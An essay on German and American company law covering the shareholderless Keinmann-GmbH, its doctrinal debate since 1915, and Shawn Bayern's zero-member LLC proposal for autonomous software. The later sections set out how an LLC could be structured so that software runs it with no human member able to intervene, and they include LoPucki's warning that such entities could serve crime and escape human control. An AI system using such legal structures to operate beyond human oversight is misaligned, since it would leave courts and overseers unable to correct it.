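# The Keinmann-GmbH and companies without members run by AI

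## How a GmbH can lose its last shareholder

A Keinmann-GmbH, literally a "no-man GmbH", is a German private limited company that no longer has any shareholders. The simplest case is a company that has bought all of its own shares. It still has a bank account, contracts and a managing director, but its only owner is the company itself. German lawyers have argued since 1915 over whether such a company can exist, and for how long. The case hardly ever comes up in practice, and the commentary Scholz (2018), *GmbH-Gesetz*, treats it as a borderline case of mainly theoretical importance.

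Software has revived interest in the Keinmann-GmbH, a GmbH without shareholders. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a US limited liability company (LLC) with no members could give a computer program most of the private-law powers of a person. Bayern, Burri and colleagues connected that argument to the German debate in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), suggesting that a Keinmann-GmbH might serve as a legal shell for an autonomous system, meaning software or a machine that makes decisions without continuing human direction. Whether it could depends first on the rules about shares.

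### The company, its shareholders and its managing director

GmbH stands for *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung*, "company with limited liability". The form dates from the GmbH Act (GmbHG) of 1892. According to Fest (2026), in *Gesellschaftsrecht im Überblick*, a lecture at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), about a million of these companies exist, most small or medium-sized and many family firms. The founders must set a share capital of at least 25,000 euros and divide it into shares. In an ordinary cash formation at the minimum capital, they need to pay in only 12,500 euros before registering the company, so a GmbH can trade for years while its shareholders still owe it part of their contributions.

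Under section 13 of the act, the company is a legal person, meaning that it has rights and obligations of its own. It can own land, sue and be sued, and its creditors can normally claim only against the company's assets, not the shareholders'. When a shareholder sells their shares or dies, the company keeps its property and contracts.

The same separation allows a company to hold shares in itself, which a German partnership cannot do. Poot (2024), in *Eigene Anteile bei Formwechsel*, a dissertation on own shares, calls this a body's membership in itself. Earlier lawyers found this absurd. Poot quotes von Hofmannsthal, who in 1928 called "a company that owns itself" a monstrous legal construct. Most lawyers have since accepted the paradox, and Poot finds that they now worry about protecting the company's capital and about who decides what. Companies buy their own shares for ordinary reasons,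 such as paying out surplus money or setting shares aside for employees.

A working GmbH has at least two organs, the shareholders' meeting and the managing director (*Geschäftsführer*). The shareholders' meeting approves the annual accounts, decides how to use the profit, appoints and dismisses managing directors and amends the articles of association. It can also decide any management question itself and give the managing director instructions. The managing director, who must be a human being, runs the business and represents the company in dealings with others, such as signing contracts, appearing in court and filing documents with the commercial register. Shareholders can restrict these powers internally, but under section 37 the restrictions do not bind outsiders.

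Section 1 has allowed one person to form a GmbH since 1980. Bayern and colleagues are mistaken in saying that the sole shareholder has to be a natural person. Section 40 explains how to record a shareholder that is itself a company (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, *Limited Liability Companies Act*, official English translation, reflecting amendments up to July 2017). Scholz also discusses a common structure in which a limited partnership is the only shareholder of the GmbH that acts as its general partner. This structure does not produce a Keinmann-GmbH, although it looks circular, because the partnership is a separate legal entity with limited partners of its own who can take decisions.

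### How the last shareholder disappears

The most obvious route is for the company to buy the last shareholder's share. Under section 33, it may do so only if the shareholder has paid for the share in full. Otherwise the company would become both creditor and debtor of the unpaid contribution, and the debt would vanish at the expense of the company's other creditors. In FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), Fest compares this to forgiving the debt outright, which section 19 rules out. If the share is not fully paid, both the contract of sale and the transfer are therefore void, and the shareholder remains a shareholder.

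The company may, however, buy fully paid shares if, at the time of the purchase, it could set aside a reserve equal to the price without touching its share capital or any reserve that its articles require and bar from distribution. It does not have to create the reserve, because the test only establishes that the money comes out of free assets. Section 33 of the GmbH Act does not limit how many shares the company may buy, whereas a German stock corporation (AG) that lawfully acquires its own shares must later dispose of any that exceed 10 percent of its capital. A GmbH can therefore acquire all of its own shares without failing the capital test, although some commentators would treat the purchase of the last share as void.

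A GmbH can also lose its last shareholder through inheritance, without buying any shares. Section 15 makes shares inheritable, and a legal person can be an heir, so a sole shareholder can leave everything to the company in a will. At death the share passes to the company by operation of law. This complicates any attempt to ban the Keinmann-GmbH, because there is no contract between the company and its shareholder for a court to strike down.

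When a shareholder does not pay their contribution, the company can start forfeiture (*Kaduzierung*) under section 21 by sending a renewed demand by registered letter, with a grace period of at least a month. If the shareholder still does not pay, the company can declare the share and any part-payments forfeited. It then seeks the arrears from earlier holders of the share, and one who pays them gets the share. If that fails, the company may have the share sold at public auction, and under section 24 the remaining shareholders must cover any shortfall. A company with one founding shareholder has no earlier holders or remaining shareholders, so unless someone buys the share at auction, the company is left without a shareholder. German writers disagree on whether the company owns a forfeited share in the meantime or whether the share has no owner, but on either view the old shareholder no longer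 owns it.

A sole shareholder is unlikely to let the company acquire its only share voluntarily, but courts have dealt with the forfeiture of such a share in Austria in 1998 (Supreme Court, 3 Ob 196/98i) and in Germany in 2001 (Hamburg Court of Appeal, 11 U 190/00). Scholz favours the view that a GmbH goes into dissolution, the switch from doing business to winding up, as soon as it holds all its own shares. The commentary cites both decisions as apparently departing from this view for forfeiture. The Austrian decision needs some care because the two countries' statutes differ. Austrian law now prohibits a GmbH from buying its own shares and makes such a purchase ineffective, with a few exceptions (JUSLINE, *§ 81 GmbHG*, wording in force since December 2007). A deliberate buyout of the last share would therefore face a much greater legal obstacle in Austria than in Germany.

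Abandonment is rarer still, because it presupposes articles that oblige shareholders to pay in additional money, beyond their original contributions, without any upper limit. Section 27 gives a shareholder who has fully paid for the share a way out of that open-ended commitment. Within a month of the call for money, the shareholder can put the share at the company's disposal instead of paying. If the shareholder does neither, the company can declare that it regards the share as being at its disposal. The company then has a month to auction it. Any surplus, after the costs and the outstanding payment, goes to the shareholder. If the sale cannot satisfy the company's claim, the share falls to the company, which may sell it for its own account. Where that share was the only one, the GmbH has again become its own sole shareholder. (If the articles do cap the additional payments, section 28 normally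 leads back to the forfeiture procedure.)

Redemption (*Einziehung*), which the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection translates as "collection", destroys the share instead of moving it. Section 34 permits it only if the articles do. If the shareholder does not consent, the articles must also have already contained the conditions for redemption when the shareholder acquired the share. Any compensation must comply with section 30, which bars the company from paying its shareholders out of the assets it needs to cover its share capital.

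A GmbH that redeems all its shares becomes what German lawyers call an *anteillose* GmbH, a company without shares. In a *gesellschafterlose* GmbH, by contrast, the shares still exist but the company holds them all, so it can regain a shareholder by selling one. An *anteillose* GmbH has no shares to sell, and creating new ones would take a capital measure, which is a decision for the shareholders' meeting. Having no shares is also hard to reconcile with section 5, which requires the nominal values of all the shares to add up to the share capital, here 25,000 euros.

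### A company that buys its only share

Suppose a GmbH has fully paid share capital of 25,000 euros and net assets (assets minus debts and provisions) of 65,000 euros. It has one shareholder, who holds one share, and an outside managing director. Its articles require no special reserve. The shareholder wants to retire and offers the share to the company for 30,000 euros.

The calculation under section 33 is short:

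- Net assets of 65,000 minus share capital of 25,000 leaves 40,000 euros of free assets.
- The price is 30,000, so the company could form the hypothetical reserve, with 10,000 to spare.
- After payment the company has net assets of 35,000 euros, counting its own share as worth nothing.

The purchase passes the capital test because the company still has more than the 25,000 euros that the capital rules are meant to preserve for its creditors. The test does not cover whether the company has any other shareholders left. The parties sign the transfer before a notary, and the new list of shareholders for the commercial register shows the company itself instead of the former owner.

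At a price of 45,000 euros, the purchase would fail the test by 5,000 euros. The company would still acquire the share, because under section 33(2) a breach voids the obligation to buy but not the transfer itself. Under the general rules on unjust enrichment, the company can demand its 45,000 euros back in return for the share. Until it does, the GmbH has no shareholder. Fest explains in the FAU lecture that the legislature accepted some risk to creditors to protect honest sellers who do not know the company's finances. That concern is reasonable for a small investor, but less so for someone who owned the whole company.

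After the lawful purchase at 30,000 euros, the company holds a share with one hundred percent of the votes but cannot cast them. The GmbH Act has no express provision on this, so lawyers apply the rule for stock corporations by analogy, as the FAU lecture sets out. Under that rule, a company has neither votes nor profit rights from its own shares. These rights are dormant until someone else acquires the share. In the meantime, nobody can pass a shareholders' resolution, so nobody can approve the accounts, amend the articles, or dismiss or instruct the managing director.

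Selling the share does not, however, end the managing director's appointment. The director's power to represent the company comes from section 35 and does not depend on who the shareholder is, so the director can still hire staff, borrow money and sue customers who do not pay. The director must still act with the care of a prudent businessperson and remains personally liable to the company for breaches, but no shareholder is left to pursue the claim.

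This director can also end the situation by selling the share. According to Scholz, advocates of a short transitional period expect the managing directors to sell promptly. Such a sale would let a manager choose the company's next owner, and so the person who can dismiss them. Fest lists a milder form of this problem among the dangers of stock corporations holding their own shares, since a management board that picks the buyers can influence the votes it will later face.

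If the managing director of a GmbH without shareholders dies or resigns, there is no shareholders' meeting to appoint a successor. Under section 35, the shareholders receive declarations and legal documents on behalf of a company that has no director, but this company has no shareholders either. Someone with an interest in the matter, such as a creditor, would have to ask a court to appoint an emergency director.

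If the shareholder instead dies and has named the GmbH as sole heir, the company pays nothing for the share, so it keeps its 65,000 euros and has no expenditure to set against a reserve. It also takes the rest of the estate, including any debts. As after a sale, the votes are dormant and the managing director has nobody to report to. But the director can also disclaim the inheritance for the company, generally within six weeks of learning of it, and the share then goes to whoever is next in line. If the will names a daughter as heir and gives the company only a legacy of the share, the daughter becomes the shareholder at the moment of death, and the company has just a claim against her. It loses its last shareholder only when she transfers the share to it.

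## The German dispute over a company without shareholders, 1915 to today

The GmbH Act has no rule for a company that has lost its last shareholder, and section 60 does not list that loss among the grounds for dissolution. Max Hachenburg, a Mannheim lawyer who wrote a leading commentary on the act, discussed this gap in a 1915 essay on companies that acquire their own shares. Some German writers have since argued that such a company cannot exist, others that it can exist indefinitely, and others that it can exist only for a time. Most now hold the last view, but they disagree about how that time ends.

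### Void, permanent or temporary

Hachenburg took the most permissive position. As Bayern and colleagues report, he thought that the shell of a company could persist indefinitely after its members had gone. The result would resemble a foundation, which has assets and a purpose but no owners. Peter Kreutz defended permanence again in 1985, and Arnd Bretschneider in 1994. If they are right, the purchase of the last share only has to pass the same capital test as any other, and the managing director can then carry on with no deadline.

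Karl Becker in 1938 and Wolfgang Hösel in 1958 argued the opposite. They held that a GmbH without shareholders is legally impossible, so any act that would produce one aims at an impossible result and is therefore void. This solution is tidy, because the share stays where it was and no company without shareholders arises. But it doesn't work for inheritance, where there is no contract to void.

Forfeiture raises the same problem, as the Austrian Supreme Court's judgment in OGH (2000) shows. A shareholder had transferred a half-paid share to the only other shareholder. The company and its now sole shareholder both went bankrupt, and the same administrator handled both bankruptcies. He collected the missing 187,500 schillings from the former holder without first declaring the share forfeited. The appeal court had excused this because he would have had to send the registered letters to himself.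 The Supreme Court made him pay the money back. It held that a former holder is liable only after a proper forfeiture, and that a company can declare a forfeiture even against its only shareholder. In Germany too, if the forfeiture of an only share were void, as Becker's reasoning implies, the company could not collect from earlier holders and its creditors would bear the loss.

The prevailing view therefore accepts that a Keinmann-GmbH can exist, but only for a transitional period. According to Karsten Schmidt, who wrote a standard textbook on German company law, dissolution begins automatically when the last shareholder disappears. The company can return to business only if its shareholders resolve to continue it, and because nobody can vote a share the company holds in itself, someone else must acquire a share first. Alfred Paulick and Christine Windbichler hold that the loss of the last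 shareholder creates only a duty to dissolve the company, and that a temporary director has to start the proceedings. Other writers give the existing managing directors a short period to sell a share, with dissolution to follow if they fail.

The advantage of automatic dissolution is that it starts on a definite date, and nobody has to decide how long a company may go without shareholders. Georg Bitter, in his commentary on section 13 in Scholz, rejects the grace period because there is no standard for measuring it. Stock corporation law sets deadlines for selling own shares, one year for those acquired unlawfully and three years for a lawful holding above 10 percent. But these deadlines apply to companies that normally still have other shareholders, so they are a weak guide to how long a GmbH can do without any. A drawback of automatic dissolution is that a managing director who has not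 yet heard of the shareholder's death, or of the will, may keep running the business as usual after dissolution has begun.

Bitter combines parts of both views. He would treat the purchase of the last share as void, because he sees no need to recognise a situation that the parties chose to create. If the company loses its last shareholder by operation of law, he accepts the result but holds that dissolution begins at once. Lorenz Fastrich, in another commentary, agrees on both points. Jan Lieder agrees that dissolution begins at once, but not that the purchase is void.

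The distinction is sensible as policy but has little basis in the statute. A contract that breaks a statutory prohibition is generally void under section 134 of the Civil Code (BGB), but the GmbH Act does not expressly prohibit buying the last share, so Bitter has to infer the prohibition from the structure of the act. In 2024, Poot still discussed the Keinmann-GmbH as a possible unwritten limit on the acquisition of own shares, alongside the 10 percent limit for stock corporations.

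### The purchase and the inheritance under each view

The table applies each view to the earlier example, in which a GmbH buys its only share for 30,000 euros, and to the variant in which it inherits that share.

| View | Purchase for 30,000 euros | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Void (Becker, Hösel) | The seller keeps the share and owes the money back | The company could not become heir; the share would go to the next in line |
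| Permanent (Hachenburg, Kreutz, Bretschneider) | Valid, and business continues | Valid, and business continues |
| Automatic dissolution (Schmidt) | Valid, but winding up begins with the transfer | Winding up begins at death |
| Grace period | Valid, but the director must soon find a buyer for the share | The director must soon find a buyer for the share |
| Duty to dissolve (Paulick, Windbichler) | Valid, but someone must start the dissolution | Someone must start the dissolution |
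| Bitter | The seller keeps the share and owes the money back | Winding up begins at death |

Who keeps the 30,000 euros depends on which view is adopted. Suppose the company becomes insolvent two years after the purchase. If the purchase was void, the insolvency administrator can in principle demand the price back from the retired shareholder, who never stopped owning the company. If it was valid, the retired shareholder keeps the money, because the purchase passed the capital test. Treating the purchase as void therefore gives creditors more than the capital rules entitle them to, at the expense of a seller who complied with those rules.

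A company pays nothing for what it inherits, and in this case Bitter and Schmidt reach the same result. If the managing director disclaims the estate, German inheritance law treats the company as never having been the heir, so the ground for dissolution should disappear.

Automatic dissolution is less strict than it looks. The managing director normally becomes the liquidator, pays the debts and, a year after a public notice to creditors, distributes what is left to the shareholders. In the purchase example, up to 35,000 euros would be left, but the company is its own only shareholder and would still have the money after paying itself. On the prevailing view, as Scholz explains, a GmbH ceases to exist only when it has no assets left and has been deleted from the register. In practice, the liquidator can solve the problem by selling the share to someone who either takes the surplus or resolves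 to continue the business. The grace-period writers would have waited for the same sale, but under automatic dissolution the company's purpose has meanwhile changed from trading to winding up, which puts far more pressure on the person running it.

### The arguments against permanence

The oldest objection, which Werner Flume, Schmidt and Windbichler raise, is that a GmbH is a membership company, and a membership company without members is a contradiction. Bayern and colleagues call this somewhat circular, and Kreutz also rejects it. The criticism is fair, because the objection assumes that a GmbH must have members throughout its life, which is the point in dispute. Section 1 requires at least one person to form a GmbH but does not settle what happens when that person later leaves. Lawyers once raised a similar objection to forming a GmbH with one person, arguing that a company rests on a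 contract and one person cannot make a contract alone, but the legislature allowed it anyway.

A better version of the membership argument starts from the Civil Code. The GmbH is legally a special kind of association, and Scholz notes that the code's rules on associations fill gaps in GmbH law. German courts treat an association that has lost all its members as extinct. But few writers today would apply that rule in full to the GmbH, since it would end the company immediately, with its contracts and debts still outstanding. The comparison supports the view that something must happen when the last shareholder leaves, but it does not establish that the company was impossible from the start.

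Flume also argued from the concept of the company that a GmbH's assets exist for its shareholders and would have no purpose without them. But a charitable GmbH is a proper GmbH under German law, even though its shareholders normally receive no profits. A share that the company holds in itself also does not permanently separate the assets from shareholders, because a later buyer will acquire the rights attached to it. Flume's argument is stronger when a company without shareholders is liquidated, because nobody is entitled to the surplus, and when a company has redeemed all its shares, because it has none to sell.

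The objection from foundation law is of a different kind, because it concerns the protection of the public. Schmidt and Rolf Steding argue that a permanent Keinmann-GmbH would let people evade that law, and Bitter relies on the same concern. Since July 2023, section 80 of the Civil Code has expressly defined a foundation as a legal person without members, with assets dedicated to the lasting pursuit of a purpose that the founder has set. The law attaches several safeguards to this form:

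- A state authority must recognise the foundation before it comes into existence. It checks whether the foundation can pursue its purpose over the long term and whether it would endanger the common good.
- The foundation must preserve its basic endowment. (A foundation that the founder set up to spend its assets over a fixed period is an exception.)
- Changes to its constitution need official approval, as does a decision by its own organs to dissolve it.
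- State authorities supervise it, and can step in if it lacks the board members it needs.

A GmbH undergoes none of this, because its shareholders are supposed to watch over it. They can also adapt its direction and internal rules to new circumstances, or abandon what they first intended. Raue's *Gutachten zur Wahl der Rechtsform des NSU Dokumentationszentrums* (2023), a legal opinion on the best form for a planned documentation centre on the far-right terrorist group NSU, treats this flexibility as the main difference for a founder. Once a GmbH has bought the last of its own shares, no shareholders remain to make such changes. Its purpose becomes as fixed as a foundation's, although no authority has examined it.

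Kreutz and Bretschneider do not accept that this is evasion. Their position has some support, because foundation supervision is uneven. As of 2014 the German states supervised family foundations only to a limited extent, and Bavaria not at all. A GmbH also has duties that many foundations do not, such as publishing annual accounts. But GmbH law has no real substitute for a missing owner. Section 62 allows the authorities to have a GmbH dissolved if it endangers the common good, but only where the shareholders have passed unlawful resolutions or knowingly tolerated unlawful acts by the managing directors. As worded, it does not cover a company without shareholders. This makes the foundation-law objection the most persuasive of the four. However, it is mainly an objection to such a company existing permanently, and does not require treating a company that inherits its own share as void from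 the beginning.

Sanders, Neitzel and colleagues (2024) published a draft law for a proposed German form, the company with locked assets (*Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*), which would also permanently bar its owners from taking profits. It would still have members. Under the plans discussed in 2026, they could not sell their membership and would have to fill the company's organs from among themselves.

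The remaining objection is that a Keinmann-GmbH cannot make the decisions an organisation must be able to make for the law to treat it as a person. Its shareholders' meeting cannot decide anything because the company may not vote its own shares. A minority of writers would let it vote them, but in practice the managing director would then cast the votes and supervise himself.

The objection overstates the paralysis, because the managing director can still take all the ordinary business decisions and a court can replace one who dies. GmbH law also leaves the company's internal organisation largely to its articles, so before the last shareholder leaves, the shareholders could use the articles to give an advisory board the power to appoint and dismiss managing directors and to approve the accounts. Bayern and colleagues have suggested that software could supply the missing decisions. However,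 the articles cannot delegate the power to amend them, so a permanent Keinmann-GmbH would have rules that nobody could change, even if its business had become pointless. The objection therefore rests on a practical concern as well as a theory of what a legal person must be.

Creditor protection alone is a weak argument against letting a GmbH exist permanently without shareholders. The 30,000-euro purchase leaves the share capital intact, the ban on paying it out to shareholders still applies, and no shareholder is left to press for dividends. Creditors lose an owner with a reason to sue a careless managing director, but if the company becomes insolvent, the administrator can bring that claim.

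### Why a rare case became a test of theory

There is little case law on this debate. The only cases Scholz cites on the Keinmann-GmbH are the two forfeiture cases, one of them Austrian. Yet at least four German monographs on companies without shareholders appeared between 1979 and 1994, and the company-law scholar Holger Fleischer has called the topic a "dogmatic touchstone", meaning a test of legal doctrine.

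A company without members tests doctrine because an ordinary company has members, assets and people who act for it, so nobody has to decide which of these makes it a legal person. Once the members are gone, a lawyer has to say whether the company was ever more than an arrangement between them.

The dispute is much older than the GmbH. Fleischer (2023), in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*, traces it to Friedrich Carl von Savigny and Otto von Gierke. Savigny wrote in 1840 that a legal person is an artificial subject assumed for legal purposes. In his view, a corporation's rights belong to an "ideal whole" and not to its members, even collectively, so the corporation remains the same when every member changes. Gierke found this view lifeless. He saw an association as a real person, composed of human beings, that had a will and acted through its organs.

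Hachenburg's thesis is easier to reconcile with Savigny's theory than with Gierke's. If the members never held the company's rights, the company can survive their departure. Savigny was writing about the replacement of members, though, so his argument would have to be extended to cover a corporation with none. Gierke saw the corporation as a composite person, which is hard to imagine without members, even if a human managing director still acts for it.

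However, Savigny might not have sided with Hachenburg. He insisted that only the state could create a legal person, because leaving this to private choice would cause uncertainty and invite abuse. The foundation-law objection rests on much the same concern. A lawyer could fully accept Savigny's account of the corporation, see no contradiction in a GmbH without shareholders, and still refuse to let a shareholder create a permanent one by selling a share.

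## Shawn Bayern's zero-member LLC and its critics, 2014 to 2026

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares and so has no owner left. He thought of the modern corporation as a machine with artificial intelligence. His ownerless corporation was an American version of the Keinmann-GmbH, and it remained a thought experiment until Bayern (2014) turned it into a practical proposal in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*.

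Before Bitcoin, software already moved large sums of money, but through accounts in the name of a person or a company. Bitcoin lets any person or program that holds a private key, in effect a secret number, send and receive payments over the internet without a bank. Bayern's example is a program that stores backup copies for customers, charges them in bitcoins and spends its income on disk space and processing. A program running a network of vending machines could pay people to restock them.

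Such a program controls wealth without legally owning it. If it breaks a supply contract, or one of its delivery drones hits a car, the victim may have nobody to sue except the designer, whom they may not be able to find. Bayern therefore suggested that a responsible designer put the program inside an LLC, which can own the money, hire a lawyer and pay for the damage. In return, the state could ask for things such as an annual fee and a digital address for serving legal papers. However, an LLC does not shield people from liability for their own negligence, so Bayern conceded that a selfish developer would have little reason to set one up.

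### The four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique as follows:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines, subject to any conditions in the agreement.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any hardware that belongs to the system and any intellectual property that covers it.
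4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The second step rests on a premise from Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, that agreements are "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that the two have the same structure. A contract attaches consequences to conditions (if the buyer pays by Friday, the seller must deliver), and a condition can be the output of a program. Some business owners already receive payments under formulas that software calculates and nobody follows in detail, and courts would enforce the result. Bayern argues that if an operating agreement can make one payment depend on a program, it can make every decision depend on one.

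The only technical requirement is that a court can establish what the program's output was. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, so a simple escrow program, which holds money until both sides have performed, would be enough. Bayern's colleague Lauren Henry Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that a drafter can be as precise as necessary.

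The premise is sound while an LLC has members, because a member can sue when somebody ignores the program, but it is weaker once the members have left. If a human contractor holds the password to the company's bank account and stops following the program's instructions, the operating agreement still binds the company and the company can enforce its rights, but the program has to detect the problem and instruct a lawyer. Bayern saw the same difficulty with lawsuits against the company, which it would lose by default if it did not respond, and he suggested keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start. This is less of an obstacle than it was in 2014, because AI agents can now carry out long tasks by themselves.

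Bayern uses "legal personhood" to mean the ability to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, employ people and hold shares in other companies, but not to vote, marry or claim constitutional rights such as free speech. Strictly speaking, the software does not acquire even this limited personhood. In his 2021 book, *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern accepts that a robot cannot hold title to a house and describes software as "inhabiting" an LLC that can. This fits a leading restatement of American agency law, which treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a principal or an agent. Because the LLC is the user, an order that the program places is the LLC's own order.

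### What the LLC statutes permit

The law of the state where the founder formed the LLC determines whether it survives the founder's departure. Bayern counts more than twenty states that base their LLC law on a model act from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for states to adopt. Under section 701 of the commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), an LLC dissolves once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days, unless before then the people entitled to most of its distributions agree to admit a new member and that person joins. Utah, for example, has the same rule in the Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024).

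So far this resembles the German view that a company without shareholders can exist only for a transitional period, but an operating agreement can change the American rule. Section 105 of the uniform act lists everything that an operating agreement may not alter. The list includes the grounds on which a court can dissolve the company, but not the 90 days. The drafters' comment on section 701 confirms this. It describes all the section's causes of dissolution as default rules (rules that apply unless the parties agree otherwise), except dissolution by a court or by the state's filing office. A founder could therefore replace the 90 days with 900 years or delete the rule, so Bayern is right as far as the text of the uniform act goes.

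Leaving takes more drafting than the fourth step suggests. By default, a member who withdraws before the company has finished winding up does so wrongfully and owes the company compensation for any damage, so the agreement should permit the withdrawal. A founder who leaves also keeps the right to receive distributions, and therefore a claim to the memberless LLC's profits, unless they give up or transfer that right. Under German law, by contrast, a GmbH that has bought its last share owes the seller only the price.

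A more serious problem is oversight. Under section 701, only a member can ask a court to dissolve the company because its business is unlawful or because those in control are acting fraudulently. The drafters made these grounds mandatory, but a company without members has nobody who can invoke them. The filing office can dissolve an LLC under section 708 only if it fails to pay its fees or taxes to that office, fails to file its periodic report, or goes 60 days without a registered agent to receive legal papers. Software could easily meet these requirements. Bayern points out that a zero-member LLC remains subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. Regulation and lawsuits are real constraints, but the uniform act's dissolution powers would do little against a memberless company that files its reports, pays its fees and taxes, and keeps a registered agent. Section 62 of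 the GmbH Act leaves much the same gap in Germany.

New York's statute is weaker support than Bayern suggests. In an article for the Oxford law faculty's blog, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, he describes it as explicitly permitting an LLC to exist without members for 180 days or any other period in the operating agreement. Under the full provision, in the New York State Senate's *Section 701 Dissolution* (2014), an LLC dissolves at any time it has no members unless, within the 180 days or the agreed period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing both to continue the company and to the admission of a new member. The new member's admission takes effect from the moment the last one left.

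The period is thus a deadline for finding a replacement, whose membership is backdated so that the company is never treated as having been without a member. A founder could try setting the deadline at 900 years, but until somebody joined, nobody would know whether the company had dissolved on the day the founder left. The exception also opens with the words "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement". Because these words qualify the exception and not the main rule, the more natural reading is that the parties may change the exception's terms or exclude it, although Bayern could read them as permission to drop the need for a new member. A founder would do better to choose a state that follows the uniform act, or Virginia, whose statute, according to Bayern, sets no default time limit for replacing the last member.

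### Scherer's objection and Bayern's reply

The lawyer Matthew Scherer attacked the technique in a series of blog posts in 2017 and in an article in the *Nevada Law Journal* in 2019. His central claim is that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. New York defines an LLC as an unincorporated organisation "of one or more persons", and LLC statutes generally assume that members or managers run the company. Scherer also took the words "him or her" in New York's provision on managers as a sign that the legislature wanted humans to have ultimate control. He concluded that courts would reject the technique as absurd.

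Bayern answers the definitional objections well. New York's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the section on dissolution deals separately with the loss of the last member. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so an LLC with no managers and no members fits. As for the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Scherer's definitional argument has the same weakness as the German objection that a membership company without members is a contradiction.

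However, Bayern goes too far in arguing that the drafters of the uniform act deliberately allowed companies to begin life without members. He relies on the act's 2006 version, which provided for "shelf" LLCs that a lawyer could register and keep until a client needed one. But according to the drafters' own preface, such an LLC did not come into existence until it had a member and the organiser had made a second filing. The 2013 amendments require at least one member at formation, which according to the comment rules out a shelf LLC. Bayern's technique survives because the founder is a member at formation, but the history shows that the drafters were wary of companies without members. The best evidence that they tolerated such companies at all is the 90-day rule, which is meant to end that situation.

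The remaining objection is that Bayern's literal reading is absurd. Bayern says he would avoid a literal reading that led to bad results, but he argues that a court would face the question in a concrete case rather than in the abstract. He imagines a robot that causes its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot is behind the company and sue. Bayern asks what they have lost, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money.

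The point about standing is strong, since it is hard to see what claim the neighbours would have. But dissolution does not undo past sales. Under the uniform act, the LLC would keep the house while it wound up its affairs, sell it, pay its creditors and distribute the surplus to whoever held the rights to distributions. If the founder had kept those rights and the company had no debts, the founder would receive the 390,000 dollars. A court could therefore hold that the LLC had dissolved without being unfair to the seller or anyone else who had dealt with it.

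Bayern also notes that a dissolved LLC continues to exist and that an algorithm could control its winding up. This is true for a while, but if the company has no members, the uniform act allows the last member's legal representative to take over the winding up. If the representative does nothing, those entitled to distributions can appoint someone, or one of them can ask a court to do so. The operating agreement cannot remove the court's power. Dissolution would therefore tend to bring humans back into the company's affairs if anyone still had a financial interest in it.

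In 2019 Bayern could cite no judgment on a memberless LLC run by software, so his account of how courts would respond is a prediction. It is more convincing under the uniform act, where the drafters' comment supports him, than in New York.

### Members without control

Bayern has two alternatives in case the fourth step fails. In the first, the founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with operating agreements that defer to software. A admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder leaves both. Each company is then the other's only member, so the rule on companies without members does not apply. Corporate statutes such as Delaware's bar the voting of shares held in this circular way, because directors could otherwise use them to entrench themselves. Bayern finds no such rule in the typical LLC statute, and the scheme does not need the two companies to vote.

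This fully answers the objection that an LLC must have a member, but not Scherer's deeper claim that human beings must ultimately be in control. A judge who accepted that claim would be unlikely to rule differently just because the founder had set up two LLCs instead of one. The arrangement is also fragile. If A fails to pay its fees, the state can dissolve it. Once A has wound up and ceased to exist, B loses its only member and the 90 days begin to run, unless B's agreement also provides for that.

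The second alternative keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum to join an LLC whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or amendment. Twenty have agreed in advance to vote no, so at most 980 could vote yes. In a more realistic version, the members are four supporters of the project who can interfere with the algorithm only if they all agree, and who promise each other not to try.

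Bayern asks whether an LLC like this really differs from one with no members. Under the uniform act it does, because each of the 1,000 members could ask a court to dissolve the company for illegality, fraud or oppression. The operating agreement cannot take those grounds away or unreasonably restrict the members' rights to information. Courts grant dissolution sparingly, as Bayern says, and the members may have promised not to sue. Still, a zero-member LLC has no members who could bring its conduct before a judge, so a court could accept the first arrangement and reject the second without contradicting itself.

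He adds that people could ignore the law, because operating agreements are private and a founder could invent a member and probably escape notice. Even if he is right that the law would go unenforced, that doesn't help anyone who needs the company to survive a lawsuit.

### Why one state might be enough

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts decide questions about a company's internal organisation by the law of the state where it was formed. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court described the doctrine as the principle that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs. The uniform act contains the same rule for LLCs, and an operating agreement cannot change it. If even one state accepts zero-member LLCs, a founder can form one there and do business elsewhere. Other states will normally require the LLC to register, but registration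 does not affect its membership rules.

The doctrine covers only internal affairs, which, as the drafters of the uniform act point out, do not include the power to bind a company to outsiders. If software orders goods for a Virginia LLC from a seller in Ohio, Virginia law decides whether the company can exist without members, but may not decide whether the order binds it. Each state can also apply its own rules on licensing, consumer protection and negligence. One permissive state would therefore secure the company's existence and internal rules, the part of the technique that Scherer disputes. It could not guarantee that banks and trading partners would deal with the company.

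### LoPucki's warning and the legislation

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control an LLC under existing law, and argued that it could control many other kinds of company too. He expected such companies to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish is an advantage. A company would give the software a legal identity behind which it could trade and accumulate wealth, and American governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki was alarmed by how easily companies can move between states. Because states also compete for registrations, he doubted that any one government could enforce a ban, and he wrote that the survival of the human race might depend on getting this right.

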